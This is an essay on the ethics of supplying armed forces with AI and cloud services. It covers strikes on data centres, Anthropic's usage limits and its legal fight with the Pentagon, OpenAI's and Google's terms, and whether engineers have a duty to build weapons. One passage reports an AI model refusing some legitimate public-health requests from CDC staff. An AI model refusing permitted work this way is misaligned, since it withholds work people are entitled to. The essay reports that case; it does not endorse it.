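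Klonowska and Schmitt think there is too little public information for a definite verdict on the Iranian strikes, but Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) calls them likely war crimes. On the public evidence, the strikes were probably unlawful, though proof that American officers were using those servers to choose targets would change that.

Even with such proof, lawyers would disagree about how to count the harm. The United States and Israel hold that if armed forces use part of an indivisible building, the whole building is a military objective, so an attacker need not weigh the damage to civilian servers inside it. The ICRC holds that the attacker must weigh it. On either view, inconvenience such as losing access to a banking app counts only if it leads to something like hunger or injury. Lawyers have not settled whether data is an object, so the permanent loss of civilian records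 might not count in law. It should still count morally, because a clinic that loses its patients' histories has suffered real harm.

Walzer's distinction does not fit data centres well, because the same machines can serve soldiers in combat and people making everyday purchases. If the centres were running Maven, Walzer could treat the engineers on shift like workers in a tank factory, but Iran would still have had to accept some risk to its own forces to spare civilians nearby.

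McMahan's verdict depends partly on whether the American and Israeli war was just. If it was, Iran had no right to attack even the American bases. If it was unjust, as Cardinal McElroy said, Iran could justly attack those responsible for the threat, and an engineer who knowingly supported the air strikes might have been among them. On Fabre's approach, a technician who cooled the building for hundreds of customers had probably contributed too little to be liable. McMahan's verdict also depends on whether the attack could weaken the air campaign. If the armed forces kept copies of their systems elsewhere, the attack would have done little except harm Amazon's other customers.

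On 31 March the Revolutionary Guard went further and declared eighteen American technology companies legitimate targets, including Palantir, Intel, Tesla and Google. It told their employees to leave their workplaces at once and warned everyone living within a kilometre. Neither the law nor any of the three philosophers' views supports treating everyone at a company as a target just because it has military customers.

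States other than Iran have also attacked data centres. American and Israeli forces reportedly bombed at least two in March, and Russia and Ukraine have since attacked each other's. *Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Milanovic and Schmitt, 2026) examines the legal justifications Russia and Ukraine offered. Cloud companies therefore now have to consider whom they endanger when they put a targeting system in the same building as a bank's records. States are legally required to take feasible precautions for civilians under their control, and Klonowska and Schmitt (2026) point out in *Data Centers at War* that where data centres are put in peacetime may determine the risk to them. South Korea keeps sensitive defence documents in a separate military centre, and when North Korea attacked that centre in 2017, civilian services were unaffected.

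Separating military from civilian computing puts the people who run the military centre at risk. The Intercept (2026) quotes the law scholar Ioannis Kalpouzos as saying that a centre used "solely or primarily for military applications is targetable", so its engineers would be working in an obvious target. But they can know this when they take the job, whereas a bank's customers don't know whose software runs alongside the bank's in a shared data centre.

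## Companies that limit how armed forces use their products

A company can sell a product to an army and forbid some uses of it. Software companies do this routinely, since customers usually have to accept a usage policy. In February 2026 the American government punished the AI company Anthropic for insisting on two such limits. President Trump and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused the company of trying to dictate how the country's armed forces fight. In effect, they appealed to legitimate authority, the condition that only someone with the proper standing may wage war.

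### Does a supplier usurp the state's authority?

The argument against such limits has three steps:

1. Only the state has the authority to decide on war and to direct how its forces fight.
2. A company that forbids a lawful use of its product takes part of that decision for itself.
3. So a company that supplies the armed forces should permit every lawful use.

Lonsdale, who co-founded Palantir and invested early in Anduril, writes in *Our Duties as Defense Technologists* that "it isn't our job to decide questions of war and peace", because that authority rests with the people and their elected representatives. Stimson (2026), in *Just War Theory in a Changing World Order*, traces this idea to Augustine, who reserved the power to declare war for the supreme authority. Stimson concludes that war must not be left to companies, factions or mobs.

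Lonsdale is worried about entrepreneurs who profit from weapons and may push the country towards war. He does not discuss suppliers that hold something back, and the two cases are different. A company that sends mercenaries to overthrow a foreign government is waging war without authority, whereas a company that refuses to sell a missile leaves its government free to fight with other missiles. The opposing argument starts from this difference:

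1. Legitimate authority determines who may wage war.
2. Authority to wage war does not include a right to everyone's help.
3. A company that refuses to supply a product for some use neither wages war nor stops the state from waging it.
4. So the company may refuse without usurping anyone's authority.

American law supports the second premise up to a point. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he could not do so without authority from Congress. A legislature can create a duty to help, as it does with conscription, but the duty then comes from that particular law. Legitimate authority is only one of the conditions for a just war. A parliament can vote, by proper procedure, to invade a harmless neighbour. If the state's authority obliged companies to permit every lawful use, they would have to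 help with that invasion.

The third premise is weaker when an army depends on a single supplier. In September 2022 Ukraine asked SpaceX to extend its Starlink satellite service to the coast of Crimea, so that naval drones could attack the Russian fleet there. Elon Musk refused, and later said that agreeing would have made the company complicit in a major act of war. Nobody else could provide the same service at short notice, so Musk had a large say in whether the attack could succeed. Even if SpaceX had the right to refuse, Musk probably made the wrong decision, since Ukraine was defending itself and warships are legitimate military targets.

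The timing of a company's limits matters because a government that knows before signing that a product may not steer autonomous weapons can buy something else for that job, while one that finds out in the middle of an operation cannot. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, accepts that a company may decline the government's business but objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of a product the armed forces rely on. But if a company may decline all of the government's business, it should also be able to decline part of it in advance by selling only for certain uses.

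Thayer's point about uncertainty is stronger. Contract terms often leave borderline cases unclear, and an officer with two minutes to act should not have to wonder whether "autonomous warfare" includes a gun that shoots down drones. Companies can reduce this problem by working through such cases with the customer before signing.

An opinion piece in The Irish Times (2026) argues that individual companies should not decide how armed forces use their products. That is the right aim, because a law on autonomous weapons would bind every supplier and voters could get it changed. But the UN talks on such weapons will last until at least the end of 2028. In the meantime, a company that agrees to "all lawful uses" has also made a decision, because it has agreed to help with anything the law has not yet forbidden.

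### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's AI model, Claude, in 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Defense Department, which the government now calls the Department of War, signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Anthropic's terms allowed the department to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

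That autumn the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how serious a mistake could be. The company argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

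On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, the department would declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused two days later. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the armed forces could have commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. Within a week the department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label Congress had created for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems.

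The department argued that it could no longer trust the company. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Amodei, said that Anthropic had suggested the department could call it in real time to ask for an exception to one of the limits. If so, the offer was a mistake. Anthropic may have meant to be flexible, but the arrangement would have involved a company executive in a decision that an officer had to make during an operation. A flat prohibition would have been better. Michael also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in one operation, but Amodei had told the department that he had no objection to that operation. Judge Rita Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any control beyond the two limits.

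Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) explains that the company sued in two courts because the government had made two designations under different statutes. In California, Lin suspended the first designation in March and ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism. She noted that on 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael had written to Amodei that the two sides were "very close". She said the department was free to choose its suppliers and did not have to keep buying Claude.

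In the second case, however, the federal appeals court in Washington has ruled for the government. The D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026) of 8 April left the other designation in force while the case continued. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges did not want to manage how the department obtained AI during an active conflict, and thought the financial risk to one company was relatively contained. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports the court's reasoning that the department could reasonably fear Anthropic would redesign Claude so that it would not do work the department believed the contract allowed. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work.

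On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarizes the company's argument that companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to the request. The designation stands unless the full court overturns the decision.

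The argument from legitimate authority does not justify everything the government did. A state that may direct its own forces may also choose what they buy, but it does not follow that it may stop its contractors from using the same supplier for their payroll. Anthropic told the appeals court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Few companies could afford to lose that much by refusing, even if they had the right to refuse.

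### How good were the two limits?

Neither court had to decide whether Anthropic had chosen the right limits. The limit on autonomous warfare is fairly easy to reconcile with the state's authority, because it rested on what the product could do. An aircraft manufacturer can similarly state a maximum load without trying to command the air force. Fourteen scholars, including Camosy, wrote to the appeals court as Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists (2026). They supported the limit for Camosy's stricter reason, that the in bello conditions always require human judgment. Their objection would remain even if the models became reliable enough to resolve Anthropic's. Even Stimson, who wants to keep companies out of decisions about war, says that humans must approve lethal targeting decisions.

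Just war theory barely applies to the other limit, on domestic surveillance, because a government that watches its own citizens is not fighting a war. The scholars relied instead on privacy and on the Catholic principle of subsidiarity, which holds that the smallest competent body should make a decision. The limit protected only Americans.

Anthropic set no ad bellum limits. Amodei said that military decisions belonged to the department and that the company had never objected to a particular operation. This is close to the position of soldiers in Walzer's theory, who may leave it to their leaders to judge whether a war is just. The United States attacked Iran the day after Hegseth's deadline, and his order required Anthropic to keep serving the department for up to six months. If officers had used Claude to help plan air strikes and a human had approved each one, they would have broken neither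 of Anthropic's rules. In that case, if Cardinal McElroy was right that the war was unjust, McMahan would still say that the company had helped to kill people who had done nothing to lose their protection from attack.

### What OpenAI and Google accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers, none of which had raised such concerns. In January he had ordered officials to put the words "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement included a ban on domestic mass surveillance and a commitment to human responsibility for the use of force.

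The wording that OpenAI published was weaker than what Anthropic had asked for. It allowed the models to be used for all lawful purposes, and barred them from directing autonomous weapons only where law or department policy required human control. The department's directive on such weapons, which Stimson cites, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". The department can rewrite that directive, whereas Anthropic's limit would have stayed the same.

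OpenAI relied more on technical controls. It said it would run the models in the cloud with its own safety software and keep security-cleared staff of its own involved. Amodei told his employees that the "safety layer" was "safety theater". As a competitor he had an interest in saying so, but software that checks individual requests may miss that a harmless-looking question about a road is part of planning an attack. OpenAI's approach still gave it some chance of noticing misuse, whereas Anthropic had stricter terms but no way to check whether the department was keeping them.

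Google once promised stricter limits than either company. In 2017 it began working on Project Maven, which then used AI to identify objects in drone footage and has since become the targeting system that Palantir makes. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to stay out of the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google said it would not renew the contract. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms.

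Google removed both promises in February 2025. The new principles mention human oversight and widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but these would not exclude an ordinary guided missile. By the end of that year, Google's Gemini models were available on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform, where the demand for "all lawful uses" of Claude had also begun. A contract clause lasts longer than a public pledge because both sides have to agree to change it, whereas a company can withdraw a pledge on its own.

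### What employees can do together

An engineer who resigns alone is usually easy to replace. Suppose a project needs at least 40 of a company's 50 specialists in image recognition, and new ones take a year to find. Ten resignations would not affect the project, but eleven would stop it. Specialists who decide separately can each correctly say that leaving would achieve nothing, but this is no longer true if they agree to act together.

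Employees are also harder to punish when many of them act together. Google fired about fifty people in April 2024 after sit-ins against its cloud contract with the Israeli government, but it could hardly have fired the 4,000 employees who protested in 2018. Employees who act together may also discover what a project is for, because the person who labels the images can talk to the person who installs the software.

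The Maven protest achieved less than its supporters hoped. Other companies took over the work, and American forces use the system today. The protest changed who built Maven and perhaps delayed it. It also kept Google's engineers from spending the next several years helping to choose targets. That matters if complicity depends on what people contribute as well as on whether refusing would have prevented harm.

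An agreement among employees of several companies would make replacement harder. In March 2026, according to the court docket reproduced by Clearinghouse, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity. Their employers stood to gain from Anthropic's exclusion, so nobody could easily accuse the employees of protecting their own companies' contracts.

Employees are no more accountable to voters than executives are, but they are withholding only their own work. Their lack of accountability is a stronger objection if a small group of engineers tries to sabotage a product or secretly changes how it behaves, since the armed forces would then be relying on something they did not agree to.

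Ethical objections may not be the main reason AI companies stay out of defence work. In his doctoral thesis, *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed business decision-makers at AI firms that varied in size, location and experience of defence work, then interviewed some of them about the reasons for their views. He asked, among other things, whether they trusted the Defense Department to use AI ethically and were comfortable with it using their technology for lethal purposes. He concluded that the industry found the department an attractive customer, and that contract law and procurement rules were among the most significant obstacles. Bowne was serving in the armed forces and wanted to help the department attract such firms, but his conclusion reflects poorly on its purchasing system.

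Bowne also found that firms prefer contracts they can negotiate to contracts with fixed requirements. Hegseth's order made the term that mattered most to Anthropic non-negotiable. Bowne had recommended that the department develop an ethical framework for AI with industry, universities and foreign partners, which might have settled some of these questions before they reached a court.

### Should a company stop making the product?

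A limit in the contract may not be enough when a customer regularly misuses a weapon. In *Making Drones to Kill Civilians*, Byrne (2015) argues that companies should stop making drones that governments use to kill civilians. He was writing about American targeted killings, many of them in countries where the United States was not openly at war. Byrne holds that manufacturers abet the killers, though they are not killers themselves, because the killings could not happen without their products. He rejects the slogan that drones do not kill people, people do. He concludes that a company that takes its social responsibility seriously should stop making these drones, and he thinks it could switch to civilian ones without losing much money.

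The claim that the killings could not happen without drones is too strong. One of Byrne's own examples, an attack that killed 44 civilians in a Yemeni village, was carried out with a cruise missile. But Byrne does not need the claim, because manufacturers can be complicit without being indispensable, as the Dutch courts held in van Anraat's case.

A bigger difficulty is that the same drones had other uses. Byrne cites a figure of about 2,500 American drone strikes, two thirds of them on the conventional battlefields of Afghanistan, Iraq and Libya. Some of those strikes killed civilians too, but his strongest objection is to assassinations outside war zones. A contract that prohibited these assassinations would fit that objection better than ending production. The American government would almost certainly have refused to sign it, and the manufacturer would then have learned that its customer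 insisted on being free to carry them out. A company should stop supplying a customer that insists on being free to do what it has repeatedly done wrongly, so Byrne's conclusion is right in that case.

Byrne relies heavily on reputation, warning that companies and their investors may suffer as the public turns against such killings. This argument gives a company no reason to stop if the public approves, as he reports most Americans did, even though public approval does not change the rights of the people in danger.

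### Knowing what happens after the sale

A limit does little good if the company cannot tell whether the customer follows it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude to do. The version for national security work recorded a risk score for each request, but Anthropic could not see the scores. It also could not alter the model or shut it down once the department had installed it. Anthropic therefore had to rely on the department's promise to follow the company's two limits.

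Such promises still have some use, because most officers follow rules they know about, and a contract gives military lawyers a reason to object when someone proposes to break its terms. A company could also require the customer to report, at least in general terms, what kinds of operation the product supports, or to let an inspector with a security clearance check the customer's records. Governments will resist this for secret operations, sometimes with good reason. A company that accepts their refusal should be more careful about which governments it sells to, since it has given up its best means of finding out about misuse.

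Cloud providers can find out more about how customers use their services than they sometimes admit. In August 2025 the Guardian reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft reviewed its own business records, without reading the customer's data, and found evidence that supported parts of the report. It could have learned much of this earlier from the same records. In September it cut off some of the unit's services. By then the unit had reportedly moved the recordings elsewhere, so the surveillance probably continued without Microsoft.

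A company can also build a limit into its product, so that the software refuses certain requests. The commercial version of Claude works this way, and in 2025 it refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, an American public health agency, even though the staff were presumably trying to prevent disease. Anthropic and the agency resolved the problem. During a battle, a mistaken refusal could lead to deaths before anyone had time to correct it, which is roughly what the majority on the appeals court feared.

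The fear is reasonable if a company might add refusals in secret, but much less so if the customer can test the product first. The department evaluates each new version of Claude before using it, and an installed version does not change on its own. A company that wants built-in limits should therefore list them, let the customer test them, and keep them unchanged until the next version. That would also answer most of the complaint about usurped authority, because the government would know exactly what it was buying.

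A company's last resort is to withdraw its product, and how well this works depends on the product. A company can switch off a cloud service within minutes, but not a model running on the customer's own computers. Once it has published a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, anyone can keep a copy. Even when a company can withdraw its product at once, it often shouldn't. If the same software plans air strikes and directs ambulances, a sudden shutdown might kill the people the company meant to protect. Amodei's offer to help with a handover was sensible for this reason, although a company that learns its product is selecting children for attack should not wait six months to withdraw it.

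All these measures are weaker when one company adopts them alone, as the Pentagon showed by signing with OpenAI so quickly. Khotcholava argues that states need a shared framework for responsible industry behaviour. Suppliers could agree never to sell targeting software that nobody has tested in the kind of place where the army will use it. A government could not then avoid the rule by going to a rival. But if a handful of companies wrote the rules alone, Lonsdale's point about elected representatives would be stronger than it is against a single firm, because the government would have no other supplier. Governments should therefore help to write the framework.

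## The argument that there is a duty to build weapons

A company may have the right to refuse to supply an army and still be wrong to refuse. Trae Stephens and Katherine Boyle give a reason for thinking so in "The moral case for AI weapons", an op-ed in the Washington Post in July 2026. They argue from just war theory, roughly like this:

1. America's adversaries will build AI weapons.
2. Superior weapons deter attacks.
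3. Precise weapons spare civilians.
4. So the United States must build AI weapons first.

Stephens and Boyle would both gain if the government took their advice. Stephens co-founded Anduril, which makes drones, missile engines and military software, and is a partner at Founders Fund, which invested $1 billion in Anduril in 2025, the firm's largest investment ever (Mathews, *With massive funding round and $31 billion valuation*, 2025). Boyle is a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, whose page *Katherine Boyle* describes her as an early investor in Anduril. In May 2026 her firm jointly led a $5 billion funding round that valued the company at $61 billion (SiliconANGLE, *Anduril doubles valuation to $61B in new $5B funding round*, 2026). These interests are a good reason to check each step of the argument, though they don't make it wrong.

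### From using force to acquiring arms

Stephens explains his understanding of just war theory in a Sourcery interview, *Trae Stephens on Anduril's Origins, Palantir DNA, Just War Theory*. He mentions discrimination and just cause, and describes just cause as having good information and knowing that an action will solve the problem. That description is closer to the criterion of a reasonable prospect of success, since an aggressor with excellent intelligence and a plan that will work still has no just cause.

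A bigger difficulty is that the criteria govern the use of force, not the purchase of weapons. They also only grant permission, so a state that meets all six ad bellum conditions may go to war but is not required to. Lubin quotes Wertheimer's complaint that writers on just preparation for war began with "some prescriptions they wanted to promote" and hoped to borrow the prestige of the established criteria. Wertheimer was writing about scholars, but the same suspicion applies to investors.

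Fabre supplies the missing premise in *War, duties to protect, and military abolitionism*, arguing that people sometimes fulfil a duty to protect their fellow citizens, or strangers abroad, from grievous harm by going to war. If so, they also have a duty to set up the institutions that let them do it. This limited conclusion seems right, since a government that owes its people protection cannot escape that duty by disbanding its army.

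The philosopher Ned Dobos disagrees. *Are militaries justified in existing?* (Oxford University Press, 2020) explains that someone can accept that military force is sometimes justified and still oppose creating the means to use it. Dobos's reply to Fabre, in UNSW's *International ethics*, starts with a person who cannot swim but could easily learn. Most people would say this person should take lessons if a child is likely to need rescuing. But swimming lessons endanger nobody, whereas an army can overthrow the government that pays for it or frighten neighbouring countries into arming.

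Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and has not had a successful coup since, but it still relied on weapons that others had built when rebels invaded from Nicaragua in January 1955. It needed fighter planes quickly, and the United States sold it four for a dollar each.

Fabre's argument probably shows that some people should make weapons, but it does not show that any country must have the best weapons or have them first. Similarly, someone who may have to rescue a child needs to swim well enough to do it, but doesn't need to be the fastest swimmer. In war, what is enough depends on the enemy, and sometimes only a better weapon will do. But anyone who claims that a better weapon is needed has to show it for a particular weapon and threat.

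### Will adversaries build AI weapons anyway?

Russia has already used autonomous weapons. Moffett (2026), in *Faster, not wiser*, describes a drone attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. The operators could no longer control the drones, and an AI trained to find fuel canisters was guiding the drones towards some near a petrol station. One drone miscalculated its path and killed three people who were running for shelter. Moffett calls this the first reported use of autonomous weapons against civilians, though they were not the target.

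The argument needs a stronger claim, however, which is that adversaries will build just as much whatever the United States does. Camosy writes in the Washington Examiner that supporters of autonomous weapons see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a state scores the possible outcomes like this:

| | Rival refrains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| State builds | 4 | 2 |
| State refrains | 3 | 1 |

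Building is better for the state whatever the rival does, and the rival reasons the same way. Both therefore build and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had refrained. Anyone who sees the situation this way has a reason to build, but also a reason to seek an agreement that both sides can enforce.

A state that fears accidents might prefer that nobody has the weapons, even over being the only state that has them. The 3 and the 4 then swap. If *q* is the probability that the rival builds, building is worth 3 − *q* on average and refraining is worth 4 − 3*q*, so the state should build only if *q* is more than one half. The state can also influence *q*, because the rival is trying to guess what the state will do.

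*Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* gives reasons to expect *q* to be high. Nobody can tell by looking at a weapon whether AI guides it, and any estimate of a rival's AI soon goes out of date. States may also believe that whoever has the faster system can win by striking first. Regan and Davidovic accept that a state may build AI weapons to protect its people, but they advise it not to frighten rivals by boasting of a decisive advantage or talking about an "AI arms race". Publishing an op-ed to persuade Americans that they must get there first goes against this advice.

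An army that tries to be first will also find it hard to be careful. Regan and Davidovic want armies to introduce these weapons gradually, approving a few functions at a time and repeating some of the tests in each new environment. An army in a race will be tempted to skip these steps, and without them nobody knows whether a weapon is precise enough to spare civilians.

### Does military superiority deter?

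Political scientists have argued since the 1970s about whether arms races lead to war. Miller (2025) summarizes the debate and adds an analysis of newer data. Michael Wallace started it in earnest in 1979 by reporting that disputes between states nearly always became wars if an arms race came first. Paul Diehl could not reproduce this result, and objected that most of the support came from the two world wars, which Wallace had split into many separate cases. Susan Sample later tried several definitions of an arms race on several sets of disputes. One of her comparisons appears here with the others:

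| Analysis | Became wars after an arms race | Became wars without one |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace, 1979 | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl, 1983 | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample, 1997 | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |
| Miller, 2025 | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) |

The difference Diehl found could easily be due to chance, but the differences Sample and Miller found could not. Miller warns that his measure of arms build-ups is unfinished. Even so, wars seem to be two or three times as common after an arms race, though most disputes that follow one end without a war.

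These figures cannot show whether weapons deter, because they include only disputes that happened. An arms race that frightened both sides into leaving each other alone would not appear in the table. *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (Gibler, Rider and Hutchison, 2005) addressed this by identifying arms races between rival states from 1816 to 1993 whether or not a dispute followed. It found that rivals in an arms race had more disputes and wars. States also arm because they expect a war, so the risk of war may have caused some of the arms races, although the study tried to account for existing hostility.

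Supporters of deterrence have better evidence in *Military Spending and War* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2025), which studied 161 countries over 75 years and found that higher military spending did not make conflict more likely in the next few years and made it slightly less likely later. A 12% increase in spending reduced the chance of conflict ten years later by about 2% of its average level, from 26% to about 25.5%. The same increase was associated with 1.8% more battle deaths a year, though fewer on the spender's own side. Very roughly, the deaths avoided by preventing wars and the extra deaths in the remaining wars cancel out.

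In democracies, a 12% increase in military spending cut the long-run risk of conflict by 3.6%, while in autocracies the risk rose by 0.84%. That helps the case for arming the United States, but less so if China responds by spending more too. Most of the benefit came from fewer civil wars, which American AI weapons are not meant to deter. Among pairs of countries, Benmelech and Monteiro found that higher joint spending reduced conflict only when they counted indirect conflict, such as arming the other country's enemies.

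Stephens and Boyle recommend a lead in technology, but nobody in this debate measured the effect of one. History suggests such leads are short. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and in those years the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin and built its own bomb. A rival who expects to fall behind may also prefer to fight early. Before 1914, some German generals wanted war soon because they thought Russia would be too strong by 1917.

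The evidence does not support a general rule that superior weapons keep the peace, or that they destroy it. In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, Glaser suggests it is more useful to ask whether a build-up is the best way for a particular state to make itself secure. A build-up was the best choice for Britain in the 1930s, because its new fighters could stop German bombers but could not conquer Germany. Germany's naval build-up before 1914 was a poor choice by this standard, since its new battleships led Britain to build more of its own and to side with France and Russia.

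### Galliott's duty to stay

Stephens and Boyle argue about what a country should do. Galliott argues about companies and their designers, in the debate with Forge. Galliott and Forge disagree about most things, but Galliott's positive case is fairly simple:

1. The more power someone has to deal with a problem, the more they are obliged to take reasonable action.
2. Arms companies are unusually well placed to foresee the harm that AI weapons could do and to design safeguards against it.
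3. If responsible companies withdraw, less reputable ones will do the work, and correcting the harm afterwards will cost more.
4. So responsible companies and their designers should stay and build the weapons well.

Galliott takes the first step from James Garvey, a philosopher who has written about climate change, and sums it up as "can implies ought", a reversal of the familiar "ought implies can". As Galliott states it, the principle applies when the money or power that lets someone address a problem also helped to cause it. A country that grew rich by burning coal should do more about the climate than one that did not. An arms company that has earned billions from missiles may owe something to the people those missiles endanger. But a new graduate who is good at image recognition has caused no such problem, so the principle gives them no reason to join the company.

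The claim about less reputable companies is sometimes true, but a careful company improves matters only if the customer keeps its safeguards. An army that wants a drone to strike near hospitals can ask the company to remove the drone's list of hospitals to avoid, or buy from another company. The army may also buy from both companies, in which case the careful one adds to the supply of weapons without replacing any bad ones.

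Galliott adds that AI weapons may be needed to stop other AI weapons, and that they could make governments more willing to rescue people abroad. After eighteen American soldiers died in Mogadishu in October 1993, the United States was unwilling to send troops to stop the genocide in Rwanda the next spring, though it might have sent machines. But a government that risks no soldiers will also find it easier to start an unjust war, which is Pfaff's worry about the principle of last resort.

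Forge's reply, that nobody is to blame for failing to prevent harm, is too sweeping to defeat this argument. Galliott has shown that designers can sometimes have a duty to build. Whether a given designer has one depends on the customer, the weapon and who would take the job instead.

### Which engineer has the duty?

A state can have a duty that no particular citizen has. A country owes its people medical care, but this doesn't oblige everyone who would make a good surgeon to become one. If air defence needs 2,000 engineers and 20,000 are able and willing to do the work, the state can protect its people without an engineer who would rather design pacemakers. Being replaceable weakens a person's duty to help with something good, because a rescuer is needed only if nobody else will step in. It does not make it right to help with a wrong that others would otherwise carry out.

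The duty falls more on individual engineers as the danger gets closer and their skills get rarer. An engineer has a strong duty to help if an attack is under way, the weapon would protect people, few others could build it, and the engineer can bear the sacrifice. The duty is weaker if any of these conditions is missing, and there is no duty if the cause is unjust.

Galliott's position on refusal is unclear. He says a responsible manufacturer should make it safe for engineers to refuse certain projects, but later writes that people have to be "tools of the state", and that it can be wrong for someone to refuse work "that everyone else has sanctioned and requires him to do". Hardly any weapon has everyone's approval, and approval does not make a cause just. In April 1982 huge crowds in Buenos Aires cheered the invasion of the Falklands. An Argentine missile engineer would still have been right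 to refuse to help.

States have let people refuse war service in much worse emergencies than the present one. During the Second World War, Britain conscripted soldiers and directed civilians into munitions factories, but its tribunals let many conscientious objectors work on farms or in hospitals instead. Since Britain could spare these people when it expected an invasion, a country at peace can spare an engineer who won't work on drones.

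Most laws on conscientious objection are for pacifists, who object to every war. Just war theory gives more support to people who object to only some wars, since it holds that some wars are just. An engineer might work on air defence but refuse to work on long-range bombers, or stay until the government attacks somebody. In peacetime, an engineer who misjudges the cause and wrongly refuses does little damage if colleagues can take over the work, whereas one who wrongly agrees to build can arm an aggressor for decades. In an emergency, an engineer whom nobody can replace has to worry about both mistakes equally.

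### Air defence for Ukraine

The duty to build weapons is strongest for engineers who help Ukraine shoot down Russian drones. Ukraine's cause is just because Russia invaded it. The drones are already killing people, as they did in Zaporizhzhia, and there is no need to worry that shooting them down over a Ukrainian city will start a new arms race.

Money alone cannot buy this protection. In Arena's *Trae Stephens on Rebuilding the American Arsenal*, Stephens says that the United States makes about 685 Patriot interceptors a year, at roughly $3 million each, and fired more than half its stock in the war with Iran. In some months of 2025, Russia launched over 5,000 long-range drones at Ukraine. If Ukraine had used one Patriot on each, a year's production would have lasted about four days. Ukrainian companies have therefore developed small interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars.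 Few people can make one of these drones find its target at night, and an engineer who can may save many lives.

An engineer in Kharkiv who could build weapons but refused because they are unpleasant would be hard to defend. A sincere pacifist could still refuse, and could do nearly as much good by repairing power stations. An engineer in Munich also has a reason to help, because the duty Fabre describes extends to strangers abroad, but more people share that duty.

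Even in Ukraine, the duty does not cover every weapon. Someone who builds interceptors may refuse to build a drone that seeks out human targets on its own. Forge's point about copying also applies, because armed groups in Mali and drug cartels in Mexico already use small explosive drones much like those at the front. The engineers cannot prevent all copying, but they can avoid publishing their guidance software.

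### The F-47 fighter

Fortune (2024) quotes Boyle as saying that the war in Ukraine "changed everything" about how young people see defence work. The war is a good reason to reconsider whether such work can be right, but a much weaker reason to take a particular job at an American arms company, as the F-47 shows.

The F-47 is a new fighter that Boeing is developing for the American air force. Stephens and Boyle's premises apply about as well to it as to AI weapons. China has been test-flying new combat aircraft since 2024, the F-47 is supposed to be better than any of them, and it will presumably carry precise weapons. By the same reasoning, the United States must build it first.

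Yet Stephens doubts that the country needs the F-47. He told Arena that he was not sure what dangerous mission would call for putting a person in a $500 million aircraft, and wondered whether the $20 billion development contract was really a bailout for Boeing. Anduril sells cheaper aircraft without pilots, so he is not a neutral judge, but the doubt is reasonable. It also shows that his premises are not enough to establish a duty, because they leave out whether the weapon is needed and whether something cheaper or less threatening would protect people as well. An engineer at Boeing may have good reasons to work on the F-47, but does nothing wrong by choosing to design airliners instead.

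## The objection that just war theory is outdated or excuses too much

Governments, like Stephens and Boyle, have used just war theory to reach conclusions that suit them. In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV gave this as a reason for calling the theory "outdated" in *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter of Catholic teaching) that is mainly about AI. According to Gulf Today's *No AI algorithm can make war morally acceptable, says Pope Leo* (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic was among the experts who joined him when he presented it at the Vatican. If Leo is right, engineers who judge their work by the theory's criteria may need a different standard.

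### What Leo wrote about war and AI

The disputed sentence is in paragraph 192, which CCJR (2026) reproduces. Leo writes that people have too often used just war theory "to justify any kind of war", and he makes an exception for self-defence "in the strictest sense". In June he added a point about modern weapons, which Winright (2026), in *Did Pope Leo actually reject just war theory?*, quotes. Put together, his argument runs roughly like this:

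1. Weapons are now more destructive than the theory's founders could have imagined.
2. Governments have used the theory to justify almost any war.
3. People have better ways to resolve conflicts, such as dialogue, diplomacy and forgiveness.
4. So the theory is outdated, though a right to strict self-defence remains.

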